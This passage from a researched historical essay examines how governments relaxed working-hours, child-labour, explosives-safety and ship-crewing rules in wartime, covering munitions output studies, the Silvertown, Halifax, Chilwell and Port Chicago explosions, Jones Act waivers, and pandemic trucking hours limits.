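The sample is small, with only nine observations for the youths, so it is hard to test whether all four groups shared one curve. Vernon's own results suggest that light and heavy work differed. Nobody assigned hours at random, and some short weeks came from holidays, illness or a shortage of metal, which could affect output in other ways. The data also leave out workers who had broken down, so they may understate the harm. A long week may also reduce output in the following week, which Pencavel (2016) examined using munitions records in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*.

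A second set of wartime data shows no clear threshold. For the Industrial Fatigue Research Board's *The Output of Women Workers in Relation to Hours of Work* (1919), Ethel Osborne studied women who cut the ends off shell forgings weighing about 140 pounds, before and after their factory replaced 12-hour shifts with shorter ones. Average hours fell from about 56 a week to 36, but shells per hour rose only from 8.17 to 8.70, so weekly output per woman fell by about a third. When Pencavel examined 43 of Osborne's workers, whose weeks ran from 25 to 63 hours, a straight line fitted the relationship between hours and output almost as well as any curve.

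Part of the reason is that the lathe took about five minutes to cut each shell however rested the operator was. The women became about a fifth faster at the part of the job they controlled, lifting and fixing the forging. Three short shifts staffed each lathe for nearly as many hours as two long ones, so at these rates a lathe would have turned out about 6 percent more shells a week. The change would therefore raise output at a factory with plenty of women and too few lathes, but lower it at one with plenty of lathes and too few women.

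### How far anyone acted on the findings

Long hours continued after the committee's first warnings. In the first half of 1916, most of the 1,326 women surveyed in munitions factories were working more than 60 hours a week. More than a third of men over 40 at eight armaments factories were working 70 hours or more.

The government first restored limits for women and young people, for whom a legal limit already existed. In July 1916 Addison told the Commons that the government had decided to bring their hours in controlled establishments generally back within 60 a week, with Home Office permission needed for any emergency extension (Hansard, 1916). A Home Office order put this and other recommendations into effect in September, more than two years before the fighting ended and far sooner than the craft customs returned. The craftsmen were relying on a promise, but the ministry restored the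 women's limit because it had learned that the limit reduced shell output very little.

Men's hours fell more slowly and with less compulsion. In late 1917 the committee advised that it was time for another substantial cut, and the ministry replied that it was considering how far it could comply while maintaining production (Hansard 1917). By January 1918 the ministry was telling MPs that men worked "very little excessive overtime", though it admitted that some cases remained (Hansard 1918). It was also encouraging factories to start work after breakfast, as Loveday had wanted, and an inquiry had found less avoidable lost time in factories that did. In its final report that April, the committee said that its 1916 limits on hours were too high and that employers could reduce hours further without losing output.

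The committee knew of no employer who had shortened hours and wanted to go back. Other employers, including some of the largest, insisted that they could not cut a 15-hour day without losing production. The economist John Hicks later suggested that most employers had never imagined that hours could fall while output held up. They could see the extra hours on the time sheet, but few factories added up what they lost to slower work, absences and sickness.

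The British government could less easily plead ignorance when it extended working hours in the Second World War. In April 1940 Sir John Anderson, the home secretary, said the government was determined to avoid the "mistaken policy" of seeking output through excessively long hours, according to Hansard (1940). Within seven weeks, as German armies advanced through France, Herbert Morrison, the minister of supply, had ordered munitions works with urgent contracts to run seven days a week until further notice. The Spectator's *Output and Hours* (1940) calculated that many employees would work 73½ hours a week and warned that the Sunday work might reduce output within a few weeks.

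Morrison's order may still have made sense as a short-term measure. In 1915 Vernon had observed 23 men whose working week rose from 48 hours to about 60, including Sunday work. For three weeks they nearly kept up their old hourly pace, and their total output rose by about a quarter. But the 1940 order had no end date. Two years later the Ministry of Supply was still trying to secure a satisfactory weekend break for everyone in its ordnance factories (Hansard, 1942). By July 1944 Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, described limits of 60 to 65 hours for men and 55 to 60 for women in manual work as "firmly established", except in brief emergencies. He added that researchers had yet to settle whether going below those limits would raise output further (Hansard, 1944).

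## Protective laws for women and minors in the Second World War

Like Britain's Factory Acts, American labor laws set separate limits for women. Reformers won most of these laws in the states between about 1905 and 1925 (Lehrer 1987, *Origins of Protective Labor Legislation for Women, 1905-1925*). The laws typically capped women's daily and weekly hours. Many also barred women from night shifts or from jobs such as mining and tending bar, or limited the weight they could lift. By 1937, 43 states limited women's hours or penalized employers for longer ones, though the laws often covered only a few industries (Smith 1937, *State Labor Laws for Women*).

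Minors also had federal protection. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum age of 16 for production work in factories that shipped goods across state lines, and 18 for jobs that the Labor Department's Children's Bureau had declared hazardous. Most states barred children under 14 from factories and shops. Few laws did much for children who worked on farms or sold newspapers in the street.

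In Britain, the *Factories Act 1937* limited women and young people to 48 hours a week, and those under 16 to 44. It banned Sunday work and allowed some overtime for women and for young people over 16. In a public emergency, the act allowed the home secretary to exempt factories doing government work from these limits without a new statute.

### How American states relaxed their limits

In July 1940 the Women's Bureau, the Labor Department's office for women workers, warned against repeating the mistakes of the First World War. Its magazine, *Woman Worker* (1940), reported that in 1917 several states had let the governor or a board weaken labor laws, and that New York's governor had vetoed a similar bill. By 1942 New York had such a law, the War Emergency Act, which let the state's industrial commissioner waive labor rules for a war plant for a limited time after investigating the plant's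 application.

In 1942, 1,276 New York plants received or renewed permission to employ women outside the normal limits, according to the International Labour Organization's *The War and Women's Employment* (1946). The commissioner refused 12 percent of applications, usually because the plant did too little war work or could still hire more people. He also refused requests that would endanger workers, especially requests to work them seven days in a row.

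Many employers at first wanted a seven-day week. New York soon stopped allowing it as a regular schedule and required either a day off after every 13 days or no more than six seven-day weeks in six months. Around the country, requests for longer hours fell during 1942 while requests to put women on night shifts rose. Employers had found that long hours were not worthwhile and were running their plants around the clock instead, as the British munitions committee had recommended in 1916. Doing this with three eight-hour shifts complied with an eight-hour limit but violated a ban on night work.

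In 1943, 20 states and the District of Columbia passed measures relaxing women's hours. The total for the whole war was higher, because Louisiana, which had its own emergency act, is not among the 20. The new limits varied a good deal:

| State | Old limit for women | Wartime limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 8 hours a day, 48 a week | 10 hours a day, 50 a week | Until April 1945 or the end of the emergency |
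| Vermont (manufacturing) | 9 hours a day, 50 a week | 10 hours a day, 60 a week | No more than 10 weeks in a row, with notice to the state |
| Texas | 9 hours a day, 54 a week | 10 hours a day, 70 a week | Permission for 30 days at a time, with double pay for overtime |

Texas's limit allowed a woman to work 10 hours a day, every day of the week. Illinois and Massachusetts gave their labor commissioners special power to grant exemptions, and California's governor issued permits to individual employers. Some states also relaxed bans on particular jobs and limits on the weight women could lift, according to the Women's Bureau's *State Labor Laws for Women with Wartime Modifications* (1945). Indiana suspended its labor laws, and Arkansas changed its standards permanently.

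Most women worked well under the new maximum. In 25 manufacturing industries, their average week rose from 38.1 hours in September 1941 to 41.2 in August 1944, while men's rose from 42.2 to 47. These averages probably include women who missed days, so scheduled weeks would have been longer. But a March 1943 survey of 155 plants, most of them in heavy industry, found that women normally worked more than 48 hours a week in only 15 percent of them. Night work was much more common, with women on the night shift at 85 of the 112 plants that ran three shifts.

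### The conditions federal agencies asked for

The states controlled their own hour laws, so federal agencies mostly tried to influence them by publishing standards. In July 1942 eight agencies, including the Army and Navy, advised war plants that an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week came close to the best schedule for sustained output. They also recommended a half-hour meal break and, except in extreme emergencies, a day of rest about every seven days. The agencies based their advice on production, as the British committee had done. The US Department of Labor's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1944) reprints the statement, which covered men as well as women.

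States kept suspending their limits, and in March 1943 the secretary of labor called a conference on the issue. The delegates asked states to keep the 48-hour week and eight-hour day in war industries unless maximum production required a change. They opposed any relaxation for minors under 16. They supported exemptions for civilian industries only if the industry met basic needs and labor was critically short. The Texas law allowed 22 more hours a week than the conference's standard.

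The Women's Bureau asked employers not to assign night work to young girls, women with certain illnesses or, except in a brief emergency, women with households to run. This last group must have been hard to exclude, since employers were recruiting housewives. For women who did work at night, the Bureau wanted higher pay, a hot meal, good lighting and safe transport home. It also advised against switching women between day and night shifts every one to three weeks, despite the British findings on weekly rotation.

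In February 1943, the War Manpower Commission issued a policy on employing minors, which the Children's Bureau endorsed. Schools were to release pupils for work during school hours only if an official had found that no other labor could meet an emergency need. For those under 16, school and work together were not to exceed eight hours a day. Employers were to pay minors the adult rate for the same work, so that they could not use minors to undercut adults. The bureau also wanted any relaxation of the law to end with the emergency that had prompted it.

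### More children at work, with most of the rules in place

Somewhat fewer than 900,000 Americans aged 14 to 17 had jobs in the spring of 1940. By January 1943 about 2 million did, according to the Children's Bureau's *Wartime Employment of Boys and Girls Under 18* (1943), and about 3 million had worked in July 1942, during the school vacation. The later figures are rough estimates, and the 1940 census missed many farm children because it took place in March. But the number of certificates that most states issued to young workers also more than doubled between 1940 and 1941.

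Relaxed laws explain little of this growth. Most of the state laws that allowed longer hours in wartime excluded anyone under 18, as New York's and Louisiana's did expressly. Legislators made most of their exceptions for farm work and bowling alleys. One state lowered the minimum age for boys who reset bowling pins from 18 to 16, according to a wartime account reprinted as *1942 child labor* (2013). The federal government's one notable change, made at the request of the war agencies, was to lower the minimum age for girls working on government contracts from 18 to 16, which was already the minimum for boys.

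About three quarters of the working minors were 16 or 17 and could legally take most factory jobs. Others worked where the law barely applied or nobody enforced it. In the year to June 1942, federal inspectors found about 4,000 minors working illegally, nearly 1,200 of them under 14. The number had risen by 132 percent, according to Collier's *Child Labor During W.W. II* (1943). Legal employment of minors was also growing fast, so the rise does not prove that employers had become more likely to break the law. But state labor departments were short of staff and probably missed many cases.

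Children's schooling suffered. Incomplete reports show that more than three times as many 14- and 15-year-olds left school for work in the second half of 1942 as in the same months of 1940. Many who stayed in school were exhausted. A survey of nine schools in four eastern cities found that nearly 5,000 of about 17,000 pupils had jobs after school, and 307 of them worked until midnight or later. One 13-year-old set pins at a bowling alley from six to eleven on school nights and from one in the afternoon until midnight on Saturdays and Sundays. Some districts closed their schools for weeks at a time.

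The federal minimum ages of 18 for hazardous work and 16 for factories stayed in force. The Children's Bureau argued that adolescents had more accidents than experienced adults and were probably more vulnerable to industrial poisons. It described a 13-year-old who died after his arm caught in a dough mixer he was cleaning while it ran. It also argued that the draft was already turning up scores of thousands of young men with too little schooling to serve, and that the country would need trained people later in the war.

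The bureau also thought that employers had other people to hire. Recruiting women, older people and members of minority groups took more effort than hiring schoolchildren, who were easy to find and would often accept any wage. An employer who asked for younger workers could not easily show that he had no alternative.

### British permits and Japan's wartime exception

The British government relaxed limits on working hours largely by permit. In November 1939 Sir John Anderson, the home secretary, told MPs that he had not set aside the whole Factories Act anywhere and did not intend to exempt employers from most of it. According to Hansard, he had authorized limited changes to working hours for limited periods, and inspectors consulted local union officials about them. But within weeks an MP said that many workers' representatives had been told the Act no longer applied, according to Hansard.

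In June 1940, many British firms wanted the rules relaxed, and each had to apply to the local factory inspector, who had to consider the workers' health and safety. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, reported in Hansard that special rules applied at about 6,500 workplaces at the end of 1940 and 19,000 at the end of 1942. These figures do not measure overwork, because many permits applied only to women over 18, the hours allowed were often shorter than the ordinary maximum, and a factory might need permission just to rearrange its hours. Britain also enlarged its factory inspectorate after war broke out, while American enforcement agencies were losing staff.

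Japan went much further. Before the war, its Factory Act limited women and boys under 16 to 11 hours a day, including an hour's rest, and from July 1929 it banned them from night work, according to Hansard. In 1940 the government let children as young as 12 work in munitions. In June 1943 the Factory Act Wartime Exception decree removed the protections against long hours and night shifts for women and under-16s, according to the University of Manchester's *Mobilising children for war service*. A year later the government began conscripting students into factories on a large scale, and well over a million secondary school pupils eventually worked for the war. Unlike American teenagers on late shifts, who could usually quit, conscripted Japanese pupils were not free to leave.

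### Protection or exclusion

Americans had argued about women's labor laws long before the war. In the early 1920s a small group of feminists who supported an equal rights amendment said that legislators should extend valuable protections to men and repeal the rest. They thought most of these laws hurt women competing with men for skilled jobs. Florence Kelley, a reformer who had campaigned for protective laws, replied in 1923 that women would always need different laws because they bore children and were more susceptible to some industrial poisons. Her allies also saw women as among the lowest-paid and worst-treated industrial workers, with the most to lose if employers could set any hours they liked.

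The war provided some evidence for both sides. Laws that barred women from night work gave plants running three shifts a reason to prefer men, and kept women from earning the bonus that night work often carried. Between October 1941 and August 1944, women's average hourly earnings in the same 25 industries rose from 56 to 76 cents, or from 62 to 65 percent of men's. By then, women were earning $1.13 an hour in shipbuilding, compared with 63 cents in shoe factories. The ILO attributed women's rising pay to the labor shortage, overtime, night bonuses and their move into men's jobs, so relaxed laws can explain only part of the increase. Women who took men's jobs were also not always paid men's wages.

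The feminists' argument applies better to the night-work bans than to the weekly limits. Employers relied heavily on women for night shifts, and a ban would have closed many of those jobs to them. Few plants needed women for more than 48 hours a week, so a weekly limit took away fewer opportunities and protected women from long schedules that often added little output. But even a night shift could do a woman more harm than good if she came home to cook and look after children when she should have been asleep.

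Okazaki (2026), reviewing the research, reports that most married women who entered the American workforce during the war had left it by 1950, though more educated women tended to stay. Other researchers found that women's employment remained higher for at least 15 years in states that had sent more men to war, but recent studies disagree about how much the war itself changed women's employment.

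### What returned, and what fell later

These limits were easier to restore than the British craft customs had been in 1919. Most states had kept the ordinary limit in law and allowed exceptions to it, so the limit applied again once the exception ended. The Women's Bureau's *Summary of State labor laws for women* (February 1946) left out "temporary wartime modifications", so the prewar standards were evidently still the basic law, although some permits may have lasted a little longer. The Labor Department had expected about 1.5 million young workers to go back to school when the war ended.

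In Britain, a 1941 order covering engineering works was still in force in May 1947, but fewer than 400 factories had permission to use it, down from about 15,000 during the war, according to Hansard. In Japan, legal protection returned after defeat and a change of government. *The Labor Standard Law* (1947), passed in April of that year under American occupation, has a chapter on women and minors.

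The American laws for women outlasted the war but fell after Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination in employment. Lehrer describes them as presumptively invalid under federal guidelines of 1972, which held that employers must judge people by their individual capacities and not by traits commonly attributed to their group. A state could no longer bar every woman from a job because most women supposedly could not lift the load. Opponents of the laws had made much the same argument in the 1920s, and it did not depend on any wartime need for labor. Title VII does not cover age, so it did not affect the minimum ages for young workers.

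## Explosives rules and the munitions and port disasters

Long hours mostly harm the people who work them, but a mistake with explosives can kill people outside the factory. The rules that do most to prevent this keep explosives in small quantities, far from people, and allow only trained crews to handle them.

The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive. If one ton would wreck a house 100 meters away, eight tons would wreck one at about 200 meters. Officials can therefore draw up a table of how much explosive a site may hold at each distance from the nearest houses. They also space the stores apart so that an explosion in one does not set off the rest. Distance limits the damage whatever causes the explosion, and training makes an explosion less likely. Both take time, because a remote site needs new buildings and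 railway tracks, and a new crew has to learn the work.

### Silvertown, 1917

Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 imposed planning and safety rules on explosives makers. In 1910, while Britain was at peace, the government exempted TNT, which is harder to set off than gunpowder. The First World War then brought TNT into a crowded part of London.

In 1915 the army needed TNT for shells, and Lord Moulton, who ran the government's explosives supply, had too few works to purify it. The chemical company Brunner Mond had an idle caustic soda plant at Silvertown in east London, with 3,000 people living nearby. By its own later account, the company strongly objected to such dangerous work in a populated district but gave way because the need was urgent. Moulton knew about the danger to civilians but explained afterward that his department "could see no other way" to get a works in time, according to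 a history of the disaster in The Conversation. That year a TNT explosion at Ardeer in Scotland killed one person. A committee advised the government to end the exemption, but the government ignored the advice.

On the evening of January 19, 1917, a fire broke out where workers melted the TNT. A few minutes later, 53 tons exploded, killing 73 people. The Museum of London's *Silvertown Explosion 1917* reports 300 injured and damage to between 60,000 and 70,000 properties, for which the government eventually paid about £3 million in compensation.

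The two workers nearest the melting pot died, so the inquiry could not establish how the fire started. It considered sabotage, contaminated TNT, and a spark from friction or impact. Three weeks before the fire, a government inspection had found TNT lying on the floor and metal tools in the TNT building. The inquiry judged the site totally unsuitable and blamed the company for negligence, according to the London Museum's *Silvertown 1917*, but the government kept the full report secret until 1957. In April 1917, three months after the explosion, a junior minister told the Commons that the emergency had "compelled" the government to use every available works, including some in populated areas (Hansard).

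Officials applying the 1875 Act might have refused the site, or at least banned the metal tools. But ministers who needed TNT so badly could also have exempted the plant.

### Halifax, 1917

Before the war, ships carrying explosives could not enter the inner harbor at Halifax, Nova Scotia. The British Admiralty took command of the port during the war and let them in, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Halifax Explosion*. Convoys for Europe gathered in Bedford Basin, a sheltered stretch of water beyond the city, and an explosives ship waiting outside the harbor's nets would have been exposed to German submarines. Ships reached the basin through the Narrows, a channel with houses on both shores.

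The Admiralty had good reason to lift the ban, but the port had no safeguard to replace it, such as holding other traffic while an explosives ship passed. Francis Mackey was the pilot of the French ship *Mont-Blanc*, which was carrying TNT, picric acid, guncotton and drums of benzol, a motor fuel. He asked the navy's examining officer for special orders and received none (Maybee, *The Persecution of Pilot Mackey*, 2010).

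On the morning of December 6, 1917, the Norwegian steamer *Imo* came down the Narrows on the wrong side and struck the *Mont-Blanc*. The French ship caught fire, drifted against a pier and exploded about 20 minutes after the collision. The blast, the wave it raised and the fires that followed killed nearly 2,000 people and injured about 9,000. They destroyed more than 1,500 buildings and left 25,000 people without adequate shelter. Property damage came to about $35 million.

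The port also had rules that nobody enforced. Pilots were supposed to report their ships' movements to the navy's chief examining officer, Frederick Wyatt, but often did not. Wyatt testified that he had warned his superior of a possible catastrophe, and that the superior had then shown him federal documents indicating that it would be unwise to punish the pilots. The superior could not specifically recall the letters, but he agreed that Ottawa had told him not to interfere with local conditions. Officials had also failed to act on proposals from late 1916 to regulate the pilots more tightly.

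The judge who led the inquiry blamed the *Mont-Blanc* alone. On appeal, two judges of Canada's Supreme Court blamed the *Mont-Blanc*, two blamed the *Imo* and one blamed both. In 1920 the Privy Council in London found both ships at fault. Prosecutors charged Mackey, Wyatt and the French captain with manslaughter, but none was convicted. The courts were deciding which ship had caused the collision, so they did not need to settle whether an explosives ship should have been in the Narrows.

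### Chilwell, 1918

The government built the factory at Chilwell, near Nottingham, specifically to fill shells. Hills screened the site from the surrounding area, which made it a much better place for explosives than Silvertown. There had been 17 explosions at the factory by early 1918, according to the Western Front Association's *Chilwell, the 'VC factory'*. Fifteen caused no serious injuries, and the other two killed three men.

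On July 1, 1918, about eight tons of TNT exploded, killing 134 people and injuring about 250. The blast destroyed the mixing house, the TNT mill and the TNT stores. Heritage Calling (2018) reports that the works manager, Arthur Bristowe, kept another 15 tons from detonating by tipping burning TNT off conveyor trays.

Three days later, a government spokesman told the House of Lords that no factory in Britain, and probably none in the world, had shown greater regard for its workers' safety. An officer responsible for the safety rules had gone through the factory less than 15 minutes before the explosion (Hansard). The spokesman was defending a government factory before any inquiry, and it had already had 17 explosions, so his praise is hard to accept in full. But neither a Home Office committee nor the police, who were looking for sabotage, could find the cause. Later writers have blamed hot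 weather and workers racing to meet production targets, without proof. Because the cause is unknown, Chilwell is poor evidence that suspending a rule causes disasters.

### Port Chicago, 1944

The US Navy opened an ammunition port at Port Chicago, California, in 1942 to move munitions from trains to ships. Few people lived near the site, so the Navy largely followed the distance rule, but it did much worse on training. It used sailors for the loading because it could not be sure of getting enough commercial dockworkers, and the sailors mostly learned on the job. Most of them were Black, since the Navy barred Black sailors from nearly all seagoing jobs and put many of them in segregated loading units under white officers. The first officers had little experience of loading ships and none with explosives, according to the court of inquiry's report, reproduced in the Naval History and Heritage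 Command's *Finding of Facts, Opinion and Recommendations*.

The commander responsible for the port wanted crews to load 10 tons an hour through each hatch. Most of the officers directly supervising the crews thought this was too high. Officers posted each crew's tonnage, and some bet on the results. The crews averaged 8.2 tons in the months before the explosion, compared with 8.7 for commercial dockworkers at a nearby depot.

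In October 1943, the Coast Guard issued detailed rules for loading explosives. Port Chicago had orders to follow the rules on separating and stowing explosives exactly, but to follow the rest only "in principle". Crews rolled depth charges and hoisted them in nets. They sometimes left out the mattress meant to cushion a load, and some men wore shoes with exposed nails. The court found that crews broke rules either because they could not otherwise load the cargo or because officers thought another method was safer. The Coast Guard would also have supplied a team with the power to stop unsafe loading, but a naval commander could decline it in writing, and the one responsible for Port Chicago had done so.

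On the night of July 17, 1944, munitions containing about 1,900 tons of high explosive blew up on the pier and aboard the *E. A. Bryan*. The explosion killed 320 people, nearly three quarters of them Black, and injured 390. It destroyed two cargo ships and did nearly $10 million of damage to government property.

The three captains on the court could not determine the cause. They thought the most likely cause was a defective or damaged munition that went off during handling, the second most likely was rough handling, and the third was a failure of the lifting gear. According to the opinion published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, they blamed nobody and held that breaking the Coast Guard rules had not added to the danger. They also thought that crews could not have loaded ships at a reasonable rate while following every rule.

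The court's view of the broken rules is hard to reconcile with its list of causes. The court gave a bomb rolling into another as an example of rough handling, and it had found that crews rolled depth charges. A later official account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Port Chicago Naval Magazine Explosion*, concludes that rising demand led the command to override "a number of basic safety procedures".

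In August the Navy ordered the surviving Black sailors back to loading while giving their white officers leave. The sailors had received no explanation of the explosion and no further safety training, and 258 of them refused, according to the U.S. Navy's *The Secretary of the Navy Exonerates 256 Defendants from 1944 Port Chicago* (2024). After threats of punishment, 208 went back to work, but the Navy still convicted them of disobeying orders. It convicted the other 50 of mutiny and sentenced each to 15 years' hard labor. Reviewers later cut these terms to between 17 and 29 months, and by January 1946 the Navy had released nearly all of the men.

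Reviewers also overturned one conviction in each group. On July 17, 2024, 80 years after the explosion, the Navy exonerated the remaining 256 men. Its lawyers had found that it wrongly tried the men together despite their conflicting interests and denied them a meaningful right to counsel. It had also tried them before the court of inquiry finished its report, which would have helped their defense.

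### How much the relaxed rules explain

Wartime factories handled far more explosives than peacetime ones, so deaths would have risen even if the rules had not changed. According to official figures in Historic England's *First World War*, the death rate in Britain's explosives industry rose from 1 per 1,000 employees before the war to 1.25 during it. Accidental explosions at British explosives works killed about 600 people during the war. At the prewar rate, about 480 people would have died in the same workforce (600 ÷ 1.25), so by this rough calculation the extra risk per worker accounts for about 120 deaths. The true figure may differ because the 600 may include people who lived near the works but did not work there.

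Relaxed rules may not explain even those 120. Factories had also taken on many inexperienced workers, who often worked long shifts, and TNT was new to British production. The risk per ton of explosive may have changed differently from the risk per worker. Chilwell's explosions killed at least 137 people while the factory used about 121,000 tons of explosive, or roughly one death for every 890 tons, but there is no prewar figure to compare this with. Factory explosions also killed people in peacetime, including 28 at a guncotton works in Suffolk in 1871 and 20 at a chemical works in New Jersey in 1924.

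The distance rule is easier to test than the training rule, because its value does not depend on what set off the explosion:

| Explosion | High explosive, tons | Surroundings | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvertown | 53 | Streets of terraced houses | 73 |
| Halifax | Equivalent to about 2,900 of TNT | A city on both sides of a channel | Nearly 2,000 |
| Chilwell | 8 | Site sheltered by hills | 134 |
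| Port Chicago | About 1,900 | Thinly populated shore | 320 |

Port Chicago had about 36 times as much high explosive as Silvertown, but only three of those killed at Port Chicago were civilians who neither worked for the Navy nor served on merchant ships. At Halifax, hundreds of the dead were children. Port Chicago's remoteness evidently saved many lives, though it could not protect the men on the pier. Likewise, the gap between the Chilwell factory and the nearest village could not protect the workers inside.

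Halifax is the clearest case of a suspended rule leading to disaster, because the prewar ban on explosives ships would have kept the *Mont-Blanc* out of the Narrows. But keeping these ships outside the harbor would have put their crews at more risk from submarines, so lifting the ban did less net harm than the deaths in the city suggest. Whatever started the fire at Silvertown, the choice of site put thousands of people within reach of the blast. Better training might have prevented the explosion at Port Chicago, but if a defective munition went off during ordinary handling, even a skilled crew might have died.

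### Safety changes while the wars continued

Production and shipping resumed quickly. Repair crews worked through the night at Chilwell, and part of the day shift started work the next morning. The factory reportedly set a record for weekly output within a month. The Halifax explosion interrupted convoys for five days. The Navy ordered Port Chicago's survivors to load another ship less than a month after the explosion, before the court of inquiry had finished.

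Governments tightened some rules before the fighting ended. The Silvertown inquiry recommended storing TNT away from processing plants and regulating it under the 1875 Act. Ministers acted only after another TNT works, at Hooley Hill near Manchester, exploded in June 1917 and killed more than 40 people. That August, 15 months before the war ended, the Ministry of Munitions classed TNT as an explosive, so new factories needed a license and had to pass safety checks.

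The Port Chicago court made 19 recommendations in October 1944 (also published by the Naval History and Heritage Command). It wanted a manual with a safe method for loading each type of munition, more experienced officers and surprise inspections. It said that loading explosives "should never be a matter of competition". At commercial piers, it wanted the Navy to load as few explosives as possible and always stay within the American Table of Distances, which already limited quantities by their distance from people and buildings. The Navy put most of the recommendations into effect before the war ended. The court did not ask the Navy to load more slowly, and it left commanders free to refuse the Coast Guard's safety team.

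After the Halifax explosion, local politicians pressed for tighter rules on explosives, but Canada's government rejected a change that would have restricted shipping. On February 1, 1918, the minister of marine, Charles Ballantyne, replied to the mayor that keeping munitions ships away from the port's piers "would undoubtedly retard very seriously the prosecution of the war". He also asked the mayor to consider what such a ban would do to the port's future.

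## Crew, staffing and hours rules in ships, trucks, aircraft and hospitals

Ships, control towers and hospital wards need a minimum number of qualified people on duty at all times. When qualified people are scarce, an employer may be unable to meet that minimum without exceeding the limits on working hours.

Suppose a control desk needs one operator day and night. That takes 168 hours a week, which four people can cover at 42 hours each. If one falls ill, the other three must work 56 hours each. Under a 48-hour limit they could cover only 144 hours, leaving the desk empty for 24. Lifting the limit would keep the desk staffed, but the operators would be tired. American regulators have responded to such shortages by lifting hours limits, accepting less qualified substitutes, giving each person more to look after, or reducing the amount of work.

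### Ships

During the Second World War, an American merchant ship needed a waiver to sail with fewer men in any class than its inspection certificate required, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Coast Guard At War, Volume XIII* (1944). Experienced men soon became hard to find. In the year to June 1943, Coast Guard inspectors examined 1,556 new ships under construction, about three times as many as the year before. That year, 271 merchant seamen reportedly died in action and 2,447 went missing. A school could train a junior engineer in months, but a chief engineer needed years at sea.

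On December 12, 1941, five days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorized the commerce secretary to waive navigation and ship-inspection laws. Congress confirmed the power to grant waivers "necessary in the conduct of the war", and section 501 of the Second War Powers Act of 1942 became the main legal basis for them. *Jones Act Waivers—Again* (Papavizas, 2026) reports that officials waived rules on lifeboats and on load lines, the marks that show how deep a loaded ship may sit in the water.

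The main order on crews, issued in April 1943, let the master of a cargo ship or tanker fill a required post with someone of lower rank, such as a second mate sailing as chief mate, but the ship could not leave with the post empty. The master first had to make a reasonable effort to find a properly qualified man, then choose the best substitute he could get and judge that the ship had enough crew for the voyage. He also had to report every substitution, and he could lose his license for a false report. The order excluded passenger ships and troopships. Its text appears in the April issue of the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1946).

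The general waiver kept the required crew size but relaxed the rule on who could serve. The Navy also exempted Filipinos from the limit on foreign seamen in 1943, and by 1945 men could count sea time in the armed forces toward a merchant license. Where the general order did not apply, Coast Guard officers could grant individual waivers of crew rules, so some ships may have sailed short-handed. The instructions give no count of these waivers.

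Accidents are hard to trace to the substitutions. The same issue of the *Proceedings* describes how engineers on a newly returned cargo ship destroyed a boiler. They had shut down one of the ship's two boilers but left its feed valve slightly open, so water leaked into it. The plant then lost power, and they relit the other boiler without making sure it contained enough water. The Coast Guard blamed their poor understanding of the machinery. The case illustrates the danger of inexperience aboard a modern ship, but the Coast Guard did not report whether any of the engineers held a post above his rank, so it does not show whether the waiver contributed.

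The crew waiver continued after the fighting ended. In January 1946 the Coast Guard redefined "conduct of the war" to include the return to a peacetime economy, arguing that the war had caused the continuing shortage of people. It then treated nearly every American merchant ship as eligible for the waiver until June 30. According to the September issue of the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council*, it was planning to cancel its remaining waivers in stages so that shipowners had time to comply before its waiver authority expired on March 31, 1947.

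Congress restored the power in 1950 for the Korean War and loosened the test to "in the interest of national defense". Papavizas lists later waivers with little visible connection to defense, including one for shipping molten sulfur. The regulations still contain a standing waiver, based on a 1964 request, for ships of the Military Sealift Command, which carries the armed forces' supplies (FindLaw reproduces the text). In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Coast Guard started what its history calls a "flexible" manning and licensing program to get nearly 80 reserve ships to sea quickly.

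In 2021 Congress made the power much harder to use, and on March 10, 2026, Papavizas concluded that it had become "almost no tool at all". Under the U.S. Code's *Waiver of navigation and vessel-inspection laws*, a civilian agency can now issue a waiver for up to 10 days at a time and 45 days in all for any one set of events. The defense secretary can require a waiver with no such time limit, but only to address "an immediate adverse effect on military operations". Both kinds of waiver require a finding that too few qualified American ships are available.

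A week later the Trump administration used the military route to issue a 60-day waiver of the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels (Seward & Kissel, *Customs and Border Protection Publishes Implementation of 60 Day Jones Act Waiver*). The war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and the administration wanted to lower the price of gasoline (Wise, *Trump temporarily waives the Jones Act to try to lower gas prices* (2026)). The waiver let foreign ships carry oil, liquefied natural gas, fertilizer and coal between American ports. In April the president extended it by 90 days (NTD, *Trump Extends Jones Act Waiver for 90 Days to Ease Energy Crunch* (2026)), bringing the total to 150 days, more than three times what the civilian route allows.

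Lower gasoline prices fit poorly with a test about military operations, so the 2021 limits restrained the government less than Papavizas had expected. The Jones Act requires American seamen as well as American ships, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, so the waiver also let foreign crews do work that the law reserves for Americans. But a foreign ship must still carry the crew that its flag state requires, so the 2026 waiver, like the 1943 order, changed who could do the job without letting ships sail with fewer people.

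Another way to deal with a shortage of seamen is to run fewer ships. In August 2024, news emerged that the Military Sealift Command might lay up 17 ships because it could not crew them, according to an opinion piece in gCaptain.

### Trucks

Most trucks carry one driver, so the hours limit largely determines how far a load can travel in a day. A 900-mile trip at an average of 55 miles an hour takes a little over 16 hours of driving. Under the usual limit, the driver stops after 11 hours, rests for 10 and arrives about 26 hours after setting out. Without the limit, the load could arrive 10 hours sooner. Arriving that early legally would require a second driver.

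In March 2020 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates long-distance trucking, lifted the limit on driving hours nationwide for drivers carrying pandemic relief. Drivers and companies decided for themselves whether a load qualified, without having to apply, which made the relief quick to use but hard to police. FMCSA's *COVID-19 Emergency Declaration Consolidated FAQs* (2022) warned that adding a token amount of relief supplies to an ordinary load did not make it eligible. The declaration left rules on commercial licenses and drug testing in place.

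The main compensating condition was a rest requirement for drivers returning to ordinary work. FMCSA's *Extension of the Modified Emergency Declaration 2020-002* (2021) required anyone who had been working for 14 hours, on relief loads alone or on both relief and ordinary loads, to take a 10-hour break first.

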